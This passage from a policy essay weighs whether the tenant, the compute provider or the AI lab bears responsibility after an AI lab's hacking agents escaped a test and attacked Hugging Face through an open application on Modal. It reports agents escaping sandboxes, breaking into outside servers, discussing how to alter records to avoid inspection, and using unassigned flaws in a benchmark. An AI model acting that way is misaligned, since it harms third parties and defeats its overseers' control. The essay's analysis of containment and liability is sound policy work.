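But this guidance is for organising OpenAI's own system. The application on Modal was part of a separate system, with its own division of tasks between Modal and the tenant, and Hugging Face was part of neither. CoSAI's responsibility tables, Microsoft's three layers and the Alliance's five roles do not cover an outside lab's agent that enters without permission, or a stranger whom the agent then harms. AWS had not published an AI version of its shared responsibility model when CoSAI's framework appeared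 in May 2026.

A defender of the tenant view could reply that no such row is needed, because to the tenant an escaped agent is another attacker, and a properly configured server would resist it just as it would resist a criminal. This is right about securing the server. But security tables leave out attackers because criminals would ignore any tasks assigned to them. A lab is an identifiable company that can follow rules, keep records and pay compensation, so it is useful to assign it tasks.

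The Alliance's own response to the July incident puts more emphasis on the agent's operator. Borah (2026), in *OpenAI and Hugging Face Security Incident*, a post on the Alliance's site, argues that companies cannot predict everything an agent will try and should firmly limit what it can do. He recommends narrow permissions, strict limits on outgoing traffic and checks that can block an action before it runs. His advice is for organisations that deploy agents, and he does not discuss Modal or its tenant. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which hundreds of security chiefs reviewed, lists liability as an unresolved question.

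### Strangers, small firms and the authors of the tables

Like the contracts between providers and customers, the tables do not bind outsiders. A table that makes the tenant responsible for outbound traffic settles what Modal can expect of the tenant, but not what either owes Hugging Face. CoSAI explicitly leaves liability, enforcement and remedies to law, regulation and contracts.

The tables still help in judging the tenant's conduct, because they show that the tenant controlled a setting and that the provider had told it so. If the provider also supplied a simple way to secure the application, the tenant will find it hard to argue that the task was someone else's. The same evidence does little to help the lab, since a tenant's failure to set a password does not show that the lab took proper care to contain its agent.

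Small tenants may also struggle to do what this view requires. The Cloud Security Alliance expects customers to enforce strong authentication, correct bad settings, monitor their users and plan for incidents. The questionnaire that accompanies its cloud matrix has 283 questions. Under its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)*, an auditor should confirm that a customer using AI does not rely only on its providers' audits, and that someone independent examines the customer's own configurations. A bank can do all this, but the two-person firm with a forgotten demonstration is unlikely to do any of it.

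Microsoft answers that firms should buy services that match their abilities, so a firm that cannot manage an operating system should not rent a bare machine. It recommends starting with finished AI software, which requires the least expertise, and advises only organisations with deep expertise to build their own models. It also presents moving to the cloud as a way for companies with limited resources to hand over security work they would otherwise neglect.

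That advice is sensible, but it doesn't remove the problem. Modal's customer had already handed over responsibility for the machines and the operating system, and kept only the part that depended on its own program. Finished software is not always available for an unusual purpose such as testing hacking tools. Still, it takes little skill to put a password on an application that only a few colleagues use, and a developer who can build a service that compiles strangers' code can reasonably be expected to know that it is risky. Lack of skill is a better excuse for failing to work out which outgoing connections a program needs, and a small firm has an even better excuse for having nobody to watch the logs overnight.

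Another reason for caution is that companies that sell the services or models whose risks the tables divide also helped write or review the tables. AWS and Microsoft wrote their own. Providers, customers and outside experts contributed to the Alliance's 2024 guidelines, and each of the largest cloud companies reviewed them before publication. CoSAI's reviewers included people from Google, Amazon, Anthropic and Meta.

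It makes sense for the people who run the systems to help write such guidance, and the Alliance's 2024 panel also included an internal auditor and a security consultant from a bank. Telling the tenant to secure a program that only the tenant has written is not self-serving either. The providers' influence matters more where they decide what counts as the customer's choice.

Microsoft's AI page says that an AI provider may choose to offer customers a security control as a configuration option. The customer can then become responsible for setting it correctly, even though the provider could have kept the protection permanently on. The same is true of outgoing traffic on a compute platform. If the provider blocks traffic except to addresses the tenant requests, a tenant that opens everything has made a visible decision, but if the provider allows everything by default, a tenant can end up with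 the same exposure by doing nothing. The table lists both cases as the customer's configuration.

### How often tenants leave something open

How much protection the tenant view can offer depends partly on how common bad settings are. If they are rare, it makes sense to concentrate on the conduct of the few careless tenants, but if they are common, telling tenants to be careful has evidently not been enough. The shared-responsibility documents don't show which is true, because they assign tasks without recording how often customers carry them out.

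The 2026 incidents are a small, unplanned sample. OpenAI's agents came across the application on Modal while looking for something else, and they also found exposed credentials belonging to users of Hugging Face and one other service.

This is not a rate, because it leaves out every well-secured account that the agents passed over, and leaked credentials are a different mistake from an open endpoint. For a useful estimate, independent researchers could scan a representative set of applications on a platform and count how many let strangers run code without any effective limit on outgoing traffic. Counting every endpoint without a password would overstate the rate, since many public websites have good reason not to require one.

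Even a low rate of misconfiguration would leave agents plenty to use. Suppose a platform hosts 50,000 public applications and 99.9 percent of the tenants configure theirs safely. The remaining 50 are open to misuse, and an agent looking for a relay needs only one. If half of those tenants corrected their settings, they would protect themselves and make the search a little longer. With hundreds of agents searching at once and sharing what they find, as they did in July, that might not delay an attack by much.

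## The view that the provider should make unsafe settings hard and watch for abuse

A compute provider can change the default settings for all 50 of those applications at once. If it limits each sandbox to a short list of outside addresses unless the tenant asks for more, it protects every tenant who would never have thought about outgoing traffic. Persuading the same tenants one at a time could take years, and some of them have forgotten that their applications exist.

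The provider can also see activity across the whole platform. An agent that tries the same trick on 300 applications may leave only one odd request in each owner's logs, giving no owner much reason to investigate. The provider could notice that one address had contacted all 300 within an hour and act within minutes. *Governing Through the Cloud* rates cutting off a customer's account as "highly feasible".

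On this view, a company that can prevent or stop harm to strangers should do so, even if someone else was careless first. This doesn't mean the provider is to blame for a program its customer wrote. The duty covers how the provider sets up its platform, helps tenants afterward, and looks for abuse. It has little bearing on who should pay.

### Safe defaults

A product is secure by default if it is reasonably safe before the customer changes anything. AWS went further with S3, its file storage service, which keeps files in containers called buckets. AWS's *Heads-Up* explains that new buckets had always been private, but customers could make them public by changing the access rules. In April 2023 AWS began turning on a second protection, Block Public Access, for all new buckets. S3 now rejects any rule that would make such a bucket public until someone removes the block, which requires a separate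 permission.

AWS had applied this protection to buckets created through its website since 2018. AWS's *Advanced Notice* (2022) announced that it would extend to buckets created with scripts and other software, where a mistake in one file can be repeated many times without anyone looking at a settings page. AWS (2023) confirmed in late April that the change had reached every region. It did not affect existing buckets, so those already open stayed open.

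That same month, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and nine partner agencies made the general case for this approach in *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* (2023), which sets out principles for making products secure by design and by default. In a post about the document, CISA quoted the US National Cybersecurity Strategy's view that end users "bear too great a burden for mitigating cyber risks". The two-person firm with a forgotten demonstration is a good example.

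But Modal already had a safe default for incoming requests in July, and its customer overrode it. Such a default protects customers who leave it in place, but it can't stop one who chooses to run code from strangers.

A provider could still make that decision harder to take carelessly. It could require a separate permission to publish an endpoint without authentication, as AWS does, and a company could withhold that permission from most of its staff. The provider could also close such endpoints after 30 days unless the owner renews them, which would shut down an internal tool that an employee opened for a demonstration and forgot. The expiry date would only be a nuisance to the university that wants the public to try its programming exercises, and it might have made no difference to Modal's customer, whose application may have been public on purpose.

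Outgoing traffic from Modal's sandboxes, by contrast, was open by default. Vercel's competing sandbox service also allows unrestricted internet access by default and lets customers choose a stricter policy. Blocking all outgoing traffic would break programs that need to download software, so a provider would more likely allow a standard list of addresses, such as the main sites for software packages.

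If Modal had done this before July, the list would probably have included Hugging Face, because Modal is popular with AI developers and so many of them get models and data there. The agents could still have fetched the private CyberGym file from Hugging Face. But they probably couldn't have used the paste sites or temporary tunnels, or connected to Hugging Face's private network, unless the tenant had switched the list off. The agents had other routes to the internet, but this default would have hindered the attack far more than another warning about passwords.

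The burden would fall on honest tenants, whose programs would sometimes fail until they worked out which address to add. A provider that imposed the list on running applications would break some of them immediately. It could avoid the worst of this by starting with new applications, as AWS did, but that would leave forgotten older ones exposed.

### Help after setup

Google Cloud argues that the shared-responsibility model "stops short of helping cloud customers achieve better security outcomes". To use the model properly, a customer has to understand every service it rents and every option in each, and the services keep changing. ITPro's *Shared fate vs shared responsibility* points out that customers cannot see how secure a tool is underneath, and that the provider does not know how securely they use it.

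Under Google's alternative, "shared fate", the provider keeps working with customers on security after they sign up, instead of handing them a list of tasks. Google publishes blueprints, ready-made code that sets up its services with the recommended protections on. It sells tools that scan customers' websites for weaknesses and look for threats. Through an arrangement with the insurers Munich Re and Allianz, customers can also share data about their security settings when they ask for a cyber insurance quote.

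A blueprint for an open code-running endpoint could supply tight limits on outgoing traffic and a fresh sandbox for each visitor's program. That would have suited Modal's customer better than general advice to require a password. The provider could also scan its platform for endpoints that run anybody's code, then write to their owners. An owner who had forgotten the application could shut it down. If an owner replied that the endpoint was meant to be public, which the provider couldn't otherwise know, the provider could insist on stricter limits on outgoing traffic in return.

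If insurers charged less for safer settings, tenants might have a financial reason to act. This would mostly affect companies that buy cyber insurance, and a tiny firm with an online demonstration probably doesn't buy it.

Google's case for shared fate relies partly on its claim that most cloud breaches result directly from misconfiguration. It cites a Cloud Security Alliance report that ranks misconfiguration third among the top threats to cloud computing. This is weak evidence for "most", because a ranking of threats doesn't show what share of breaches each one causes. Google also has a commercial interest in the claim, since it sells products to customers who worry about their settings. Its explanation of why customers struggle is still convincing, because it doesn't depend on this claim.

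Google offers less than the name suggests. It commits to providing guidance, tools and access to insurers, but not to covering any of a customer's losses, let alone those of a third party attacked from the customer's application. It concedes that responsibilities during an incident "aren't easily defined" and that many investigations need the provider's close help. A tenant on Modal's Starter plan would especially need that help, because its logs disappear after a day.

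### Watching for abuse

Better settings and advice are of limited use once an agent controls an application. Someone then has to notice the agent and stop it. In July, nobody stopped the agents on Modal for about four days.

Without reading its customers' data, a provider can record which addresses a sandbox contacts, when, and how much it sends. *Governing Through the Cloud* notes that providers already measure the data entering and leaving their machines, and sometimes bill for it. Such records might have shown the Modal application contacting paste sites and tunnelling services, downloading a very large file and joining another company's private network.

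The break-in would have been much less obvious at the time than it is in hindsight. Developers use paste sites and tunnels for ordinary work, and an application that offers a test of hacking ability has good reason to download large files of hacking exercises. The application's purpose was to run unfamiliar code, so unfamiliar activity was normal for it. Modal also had no AI workload to detect, because the model ran on OpenAI's machines and only its commands reached Modal.

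The connection to Hugging Face's private network was the best candidate for an alarm. But it came more than a day after the agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, so an alarm could have prevented only some of the loss, and only if someone at Modal had responded at once on a Sunday night.

Relays are also hard to find because they are rare. Suppose that 10 of a platform's 50,000 applications are relays, and that the provider's detector catches 90 percent of relays and wrongly flags 1 percent of everything else. It will flag nine relays and about 500 applications that are not relays. A provider that suspended all of them would shut down more than 50 honest customers for every relay it stopped.

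Real detectors might do better or worse than this. *Governing Through the Cloud* reports that researchers have built classifiers that distinguish among ten types of AI model with 95 percent accuracy, using only technical measurements from the machines. But researchers mostly tested such methods on workloads they had run themselves, and the paper warns that a 5 percent error rate may be too high in practice. Those workloads also weren't disguised, whereas an agent can hide its traffic by sending it slowly or at the hours when the tenant's usual visitors are active.

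Mild responses make false alarms easier to accept. The provider could restrict a flagged application to the addresses it contacted last month and ask the owner to explain, much as a bank holds a suspicious payment while it calls the customer. If the owner answers within an hour, the false alarm will have done little harm.

Complaints are a more reliable source of alarms, because a target that has found the source of an attack can say which application it came from. Hugging Face had recovered logs from the launchpad by the time it stopped the intrusion. A provider that answers such complaints at any hour, and suspends the application when the evidence is good, can stop a relay without monitoring its other customers at all. The weakness is that the target must first notice the attack and trace it, which took Hugging Face several days. (Whether the provider must also pass on what it learns is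 a question for incident-reporting rules.)

Reading customers' code and data would reveal more, but every customer would lose privacy so that the provider could catch a few relays. *Governing Through the Cloud* calls that level of access "not acceptable". It suggests that confidential computing might help, in which special hardware lets a customer prove a chosen fact about its work without revealing the rest. A lab might use this to show a regulator that it had run a required test. It would not help much with a relay, because a customer who doesn't know about an intruder can't prove anything about it. The hardware also stops the provider from seeing the customer's work, so wider use could make relays harder to investigate.

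### Providers as intermediaries for regulators

*Governing Through the Cloud*, by Lennart Heim and seven co-authors, proposes a bigger role for compute providers as intermediaries between AI companies and governments. It compares this role to that of banks, which check customers' identities and report suspicious payments, and airlines, which verify who is on board. Providers would secure the machines that hold valuable AI models, keep records of who uses large amounts of computing, check what AI companies tell regulators, and restrict customers who break the rules. For example, before renting a developer the machines for a very large training run, a provider might ask for proof that the developer had notified the government.

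The proposal deliberately covers only the largest users. This keeps the burden off ordinary customers, but it also means the proposal would do little about relays. One threshold the paper discusses, from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, is 10^26 operations of training, which by the paper's estimate would take about 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 days.

The scheme would be more useful when applied to the provider that rents machines to a lab like OpenAI. That provider would keep records useful for an investigation, and could restrict the lab's computing if a regulator ordered it to. But it would mainly know how much computing the lab used, and would have had no obvious way to learn that agents were leaving each other notes on a package server. *Governing Through the Cloud* says that a provider cannot currently cut off one dangerous model, such as an AI system that behaves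 like a computer worm, without seeing the customer's code or data. It also warns that AI companies and their providers, such as OpenAI and Microsoft, often have close financial ties that give both a reason to report falsely.

The US government has tried to impose one part of this role, the identity checks. On 29 January 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a proposed rule for cloud providers (*Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests*, 2024). American providers would have had to verify the identity of their foreign customers and make sure that foreign resellers did the same. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, the commerce secretary could also have imposed conditions or bans on particular foreign customers and countries. Akin's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule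 on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* traces the proposal to two executive orders, one from 2021 on malicious cyber activity and one from 2023 on AI.

The rule seems to have stalled. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, still listed it as proposed, based on a text collected in March 2025. The department does not appear to have finalised or withdrawn it since. Critics had objected that checking every foreign customer would do little against cyberattacks while harming privacy and putting American providers at a disadvantage.

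A newer rule, which BIS (2026) announced in November 2026, also deals with rented computing, but it is meant to stop companies from getting around US chip export controls by renting the chips in a third country. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explains that BIS had treated providing computing power remotely as outside those controls since 2009. The new rule took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China and certain other countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A provider must therefore know where its biggest customers have their headquarters, but the rule does not require it to detect whether an agent has taken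 over a small customer's account.

Identity checks would probably not have kept the agents off Modal in July, because the agents took over an existing customer's application. A check would have examined that customer, and the 2024 proposal would not have required even that if the customer was American. Checks are more useful against an agent or a criminal that tries to rent a machine under a false name. They also give the provider someone to call when a complaint arrives.

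### When the provider's own barriers fail

Modal says the agents did only what its platform allowed. Later in 2026, researchers found weaknesses in barriers that are supposed to contain an agent no matter what it tries.

Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, reported in October that AIR, a security startup, had found a flaw in Vercel Sandbox's network filter. An agent could use the flaw to send data to a server that the customer had not approved. AIR had seen no sign that anyone had exploited it but couldn't rule that out. AIR's co-founder Niv Hoffman said that "everything looked fine" from the sandbox's side and that Vercel needed time to find a fix.

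A tenant could have followed all the advice about restricting outgoing traffic and still been exposed. It could not repair the filter, and its own logs might have shown nothing wrong. Vercel itself says, in its announcement of a $1 million challenge to hackers, that isolation requires both the virtual machine and the network controls to work, since an agent needs only one overlooked path to the network.

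Virtual machines can fail too. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) describes a test in which a researcher at the security firm told GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model, to break out of a virtual machine on the researcher's own computer. The model succeeded three times, including after the researcher fully updated the software. Schneier's *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026) endorses the firm's conclusion that an off-the-shelf virtual machine cannot contain an agent with these skills.

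That was a general-purpose virtual machine on a developer's computer, with many features that an agent could attack. Vercel and some other providers use Firecracker, a stripped-down virtual machine with fewer such features. InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (2026) reports that Firecracker provided some containment in the tests, although vulnerabilities remained. The result makes it harder to assume that no agent could break out of a commercial platform, but it doesn't show that one could do so in the same way.

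Vercel's *Everything hackable will get hacked* offers some evidence on the other side. An employee describes telling Kimi K3, an open-weight model with no effective safeguards against hacking, to break out of Vercel Sandbox. The model explored several routes and failed. This is reassuring about Kimi K3, but a stronger model might have succeeded, and Vercel had an interest in showing that its sandbox held.

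*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026) introduced 18 public test scenarios of varying difficulty, plus private ones, and concluded from the results that escape by current frontier models is a real risk. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) compared five products and found clear design differences between types of isolation, such as small virtual machines and ordinary containers, but products of the same type were much harder to tell apart. A tenant can consider these differences when it picks a platform, but after that the provider decides how the isolation works and when to update it.

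The case for a duty on the provider is very strong for this kind of failure. The tenant cannot inspect or fix the barrier, and an agent that gets through may reach other tenants who configured everything correctly. Even the shared-responsibility tables assign isolation to the provider. The 2026 findings also give a reason to expect more than one barrier from the provider. If the provider enforces network limits outside the machine where the sandbox runs, an agent that breaks out of the sandbox still has to defeat a separate control before it can attack anyone else.

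Faster updates would help only with flaws that somebody has already reported. In its last escape, GPT-5.6-Cyber used flaws that nobody knew about, as OpenAI's agents did when they escaped through Artifactory. A provider cannot easily find such flaws before an agent does if the lab has a better hacking model than anyone else. Trail of Bits could look for them because it had early access to the model. If labs gave compute providers the same access, the providers could test their own platforms before agents with those skills reached them.

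## The view that the lab answers for its agent wherever it goes

Even if a lab shared its hacking models with compute providers early, it would still decide when to run them and how to contain them. Some people conclude that the lab should answer for whatever its agent does afterward, including on strangers' machines.

The first argument for this view is that the lab created the danger. Hugging Face faced no threat from agents trying to break in for a better test score until OpenAI ran ExploitGym in July. OpenAI chose a test of hacking ability, told its agents to pass it, and ran it without the filters that its public products have. It also stood to gain by learning what its models could do before selling them. Until the agents got out, OpenAI was the only company that knew they existed, so nobody else could stop them.

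The Modal customer and Hugging Face had not agreed to the test and got nothing from it, unlike a business that buys an AI product and accepts some risk in return for a benefit. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil, a law professor, describes the risks of advanced AI as an externality, the economic term for a cost that falls on outsiders. If outsiders bear the losses, a lab has too little reason to spend money on a stronger sandbox.

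OpenAI's decision to remove the filters can be defended, because with them on it would have been testing its filters instead of its model. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), the paper that introduced the test, reports that the default filters blocked an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, before its first action in 88.2 percent of cases. In the rest, the model did no more than explore its surroundings. Filters like these might well have prevented the July attack, though, and a lab that removes one barrier on purpose has more reason to check that the other one works.

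OpenAI left some safeguards in place. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, discussed the investigations of the incident in a September podcast, *Peter Salib on the Legal and Policy Ramifications* (Frazier, Salib and Patja, 2026). He pointed out that the models still had much of the standard training meant to keep them from doing harm. About 700 agents still joined the attack.

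### Reservoirs, tigers and dogs that bite

The idea that someone should pay for the harm a dangerous thing does when it escapes, even if they weren't careless, is much older than AI. In the English case Rylands v Fletcher (1868), a mill owner hired contractors to build a reservoir. They failed to seal some old mine shafts beneath it, and water ran through them and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The mill owner had not been careless himself, but he had to pay. One of the judges wrote that anyone who brings onto his land something likely to do harm if it escapes "must keep it in at his peril".

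The old shafts closely resemble the unknown flaw in Artifactory, the package server through which OpenAI's agents escaped. OpenAI didn't know about the flaw and hadn't written the software, just as the mill owner hadn't known about the shafts or built the reservoir himself. But English courts now treat Rylands as a rule about damage to land and apply it only to extraordinary uses of land, so a company that receives hostile commands over the internet would struggle to bring a claim under it.

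The law on animals is similar. The keeper of a tiger has to pay if it gets out and mauls someone, however strong the cage was. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares frontier AI to a neighbour's pet tiger and to blasting with dynamite.

Dogs may be a better comparison than tigers, since most AI agents do office work and attack nobody. Under the traditional rule, a dog's owner is strictly liable for a bite only if he already knew the dog was dangerous. But when OpenAI restarted the test on 7 July, its agents were like a dog that had already bitten someone, because they had reached the internet without permission in May and had taken over the package server by early July.

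These rules also cover the tenant's open endpoint. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts* is an influential summary of American law on civil wrongs, published by the American Law Institute from 1965 to 1979. It provides that the keeper of a wild animal remains strictly liable even if a third person's unexpected negligence contributed to the harm, and it applies the same rule to abnormally dangerous activities. If a visitor carelessly leaves the gate open and the tiger walks out, the keeper still has to pay. Likewise, a lab subject to strict liability would remain liable even if the tenant had failed to set a password.

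### The six factors in section 520

American courts developed the idea behind Rylands into strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities. Section 520 of the Restatement lists six factors that a judge weighs together to decide whether an activity qualifies. An activity does not have to meet all six. No court has yet applied these factors to a hacking test on a capable model with its filters off.

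**A high degree of risk to people, land or possessions.** OpenAI's agents got onto the internet in May, June and July from systems that were supposed to keep them off it, so escapes are evidently not rare. But an escape does not necessarily injure anyone, and the harm in July was copied code, exposed credentials and a great deal of lost staff time. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, supports strict liability for AI but concedes that courts have traditionally reserved it for activities that threaten physical injury or property damage, rather than financial loss and data theft. Hugging Face's claim therefore looks weak on this factor, though a hospital whose equipment an agent had shut down would have a much stronger one.

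**The likelihood that any harm will be great.** OpenAI's agents used their control of Hugging Face's machines mostly to look for information about a test. Agents with a different goal could have destroyed what they found. How much harm an escaped agent could do depends heavily on its target and its goal, and the lab cannot predict either once the agent is out.

One factor is whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk. If it can, negligence law already gives the lab a reason to take that care. People who have written about the July incident disagree about this factor more than any other.

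Courts consider **whether the activity is in common usage**. Driving is dangerous, but nearly everyone does it, so courts do not treat it as abnormal. Very few organisations run hacking tests on the most capable models with the filters off, which favours strict liability for now. Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), expects this to change as more developers, including ones outside the United States, build models with dangerous abilities. Under the newer Third Restatement, common usage rules out strict liability.

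When judges asked whether a place was unsuitable for an activity, they had things like blasting in a city in mind. For software, the nearest equivalent to the place is the network on which the test runs. OpenAI ran ExploitGym in sandboxes connected to a server that could fetch packages from the internet. It could instead have loaded the packages onto a separate machine beforehand and left that machine disconnected. If courts treated the network as the place, a lab could improve its legal position by moving the test to a more isolated network.

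**Whether the danger outweighs the value to the community.** Hacking tests are valuable because a lab that skips them may unknowingly release a dangerous model. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Ryan Calo predicts that courts that regard AI as socially useful are unlikely to impose strict liability on its makers under current law. A claimant could answer that the test would have been just as useful on a disconnected machine, so the court should weigh only the extra value of running it the way OpenAI did.

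### Was July a dangerous activity or a careless one?

Porcaro's essay appeared on 29 July, eight days after OpenAI admitted that the agents were its own. He relies on AI companies' own statements that their models are getting better at breaking into systems and that the guardrails are bound to be imperfect. He argues that if some risk to other people's computers remains whatever a company does, the law should treat AI like blasting and nuclear waste. Judges and juries would then not have to use cutting-edge research to work out what reasonable care requires.

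He suggests that "a hosting provider and a model user" might be jointly liable. He doesn't say whether "hosting provider" includes a company like Modal or only the company that runs the model. In July OpenAI was running and using the model itself, so it would be liable under either reading.

Salib did not discuss strict liability, but he gave a reason to think that care alone may fail. After an airliner crashes, investigators can study the wreck and improve the design. AI agents, unlike aeroplanes, may try to cheat on inspections. OpenAI's agents discussed how to swap test questions and alter the records that might expose them. Salib believes OpenAI's staff were trying to prevent this kind of behaviour, and that stronger outside oversight would help but probably wouldn't be enough.

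Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, disagrees with OpenAI's account of what went wrong. She argues that OpenAI's disclosure presented a containment failure as a story about models so able and persistent that they fought their way out. "The apology doubles as an advertisement," she writes of a company that was preparing to sell shares to the public. She does not accuse OpenAI of staging the incident, only of describing its own failure in a way that made its product sound impressive. She also argues that politicians who accept this account will pursue kill switches for superhuman machines when they should be making companies contain their models.

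Klonick wants rules that make labs liable for harm to third parties, along with mandatory incident reports, independent audits and security standards for internal tests. But her explanation of the incident undermines the case for strict liability, because she thinks labs are ordinary firms that cut corners, and negligence law already covers such firms.

In Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid (1990), a US federal appeals court refused to hold a manufacturer strictly liable after a toxic chemical it had shipped leaked from a rail car near Chicago. The court reasoned that ordinary care would have prevented the leak and that negligence law was enough to encourage such care. A court could say the same about OpenAI's sandbox. The evidence of missed warnings would help Hugging Face prove carelessness but make it harder to show that the test was dangerous even when done carefully.

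The Third Restatement's test is even harder to meet. The risk must remain highly significant even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and those involved could include the tenant and the target. In that case, OpenAI could argue that a better-secured application on Modal and tighter permissions at Hugging Face would have limited the damage.

OpenAI's later chronology mostly supports Klonick, because the company restarted the test so soon after agents had taken over the server. She goes a little too far when she writes that "someone left the door open", since the agents escaped through a flaw that OpenAI didn't know about and that weaker models might never have found. But the model's capability doesn't excuse poor containment, because a lab that expects its model to be unusually good at breaking software has a reason not to rely on one piece of software to contain it.

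The July incident therefore looks like a case for negligence law. Strict liability would matter more if a future lab put two independent barriers around its agents, watched them day and night and still lost one through two unknown flaws. A stranger whom that agent attacked might be unable to prove that anyone had been careless.

### What OpenAI could have foreseen

To prove negligence, Hugging Face would have to show that a reasonable company would have foreseen this general kind of harm, in this case that agents with hacking skills and an internet connection might break into somebody's computer. OpenAI would not need to have foreseen the exact route, through one forgotten application on Modal.

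The ExploitGym paper appeared in May 2026, two months before the attack, and two of its authors worked at OpenAI. In each ExploitGym task, the agent receives software with a known flaw and has to turn it into a working attack. The agent proves it has broken in by retrieving a secret code, called a flag. The researchers counted an attempt as a success only if the agent had used the assigned flaw. They checked this mainly by having other AI models read the record of what the agent did.

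| Model | Flags captured | Through the assigned flaw | Another way | Share captured another way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 69 | 31% |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 90 | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 11 | 17% |
| Four other models | 74 | 38 | 36 | 49% |
| All seven | 575 | 369 | 206 | 36% |

The last two columns are calculated from the paper's counts. (The paper gives GPT-5.5's rate of success through the assigned flaw as 56.7 percent, but 120 out of 210 is 57.1 percent.) An agent that used a different flaw had usually noticed a more useful one close to the assigned flaw. More rarely, it decided the assigned flaw was useless and searched the software for a new one.

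These figures show that agents do not always keep to the method they are given. When that method failed or looked harder, they often found another, sometimes by using a flaw that nobody had told them about. A lab that knew this should have doubted that agents stuck on impossible tasks would give up.

The figures do not measure how often agents attack outsiders, so 36 percent is not the chance of an escape. Every flag was in software that the test supplied for the agent to break into, so an agent that used a different flaw was still attacking the right target. An earlier paper, *CyberGym* (2025), is even weaker evidence, because its agents were supposed to reproduce particular flaws and sometimes triggered others by accident, including 10 that nobody had known about.

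The events OpenAI saw on its own network in May and June are much better evidence. In May, someone at OpenAI found agents using a forbidden message board and raised no alarm. Salib thinks this makes sense only if agents were trying such things all the time. He is guessing about the company's working habits, but if he is right, OpenAI would find it very hard to call the July escape unforeseeable.

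Other labs can no longer call such an escape unforeseeable either. By early September, as Kevin Frazier noted on the same podcast, Anthropic had disclosed three incidents in which its tests led to unauthorised access to real systems. The UK's AI Security Institute had reported a test of its own in which agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

### Would labs stop testing?

The most worrying objection is that strict liability would make labs less safe by discouraging them from looking for danger. A lab that runs a hacking test might have to pay for an escape however careful it was. If it skips the test, it avoids that expense and leaves no record that it knew its model was dangerous.

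Ramakrishnan expects any liability for harm to give labs some reason not to investigate their models' risks. Test results can help a claimant prove what caused the harm, and can show that the company knew of the risk, which may lead to punitive damages (an extra payment meant to punish). Makers of toxic chemicals have faced the same temptation. He argues that it is more troubling with AI because society depends on the labs to discover what their models can do.

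He thinks strict liability makes one part of the problem worse, because it gives labs more reason to release models in ways that leave less evidence. Suppose a lab can release a model either through its own servers, which keep logs, or as a file that anyone can download. A victim will find it harder to trace an attack to the downloaded version. Under negligence, the lab has to consider that a jury may think it unreasonable to choose the download, the riskier method. The jury never considers that question under strict liability, so the lab has less reason to avoid the download.

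Automatic liability could also discourage disclosure. OpenAI came forward in July, but a lab that knew it would have to pay might wait to see whether the victim could identify it. Salib complained that no law requires labs to disclose such escapes, so a lab that kept quiet might face little penalty.

In an online reply to a critic, Weil accepts a version of this objection, that liability could give companies strong incentives to eliminate "warning shots" (small accidents that reveal a larger danger) without doing much about the danger itself. He would therefore make punitive damages depend on how closely the small harm is connected to the larger risk, so that a lab would save more by fixing the underlying problem than by preventing only its visible symptoms. A court would have trouble estimating how close the connection is, since the larger disaster has not happened.

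Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, identifies a related problem in product law. Under one definition of a malfunction, a company is strictly liable whenever a safety measure fails, even if the failure was unavoidable. He calls this a "perfection tax" on safety measures. An unreleased model in a test may not count as a product, but a badly drafted rule for tests could have the same effect.

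Skipping the test saves money only if the lab can then release the untested model without paying for the harm it does. If lawmakers imposed strict liability on tests but left releases under negligence, they would reward labs for not testing. If the same rule covered both, a lab would have good reason to find the danger while the model was still on its own machines. A lab could also run the test somewhere more isolated instead of skipping it.

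That reply does less to address concealment. To discourage it, Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could add extra damages when a lab causes harm and then fails to disclose it, or when it did not employ independent investigators. He doubts that even this would be enough, and wants the law to require labs to investigate risks before anything goes wrong. Nobody has yet measured how much liability encourages AI labs to conceal harm. The risk that it does is a good reason to pair liability with reporting duties, but a weaker reason to make victims pay for the harm.

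### Would tenants stop caring?

Even if the lab always pays for the damage its agent does, a tenant still has a reason to put a password on its application. An application that is open to a lab's agent is also open to criminals, who will not compensate the tenant for stolen data or a larger computing bill.

Making the lab strictly liable also doesn't excuse the tenant from liability for its own negligence. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that labs are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but companies that host or deploy models may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm.

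Model legislation published by the Future of Life Institute, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), takes a similar approach. It would make the developers of the largest models strictly liable, but only for catastrophes, such as 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, a billion dollars of property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. It would exempt infrastructure providers and end users from this new liability and leave existing negligence claims in place. The July attack appears to fall far short of these thresholds, so Hugging Face would still have to rely on other law.

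### Is negligence enough?

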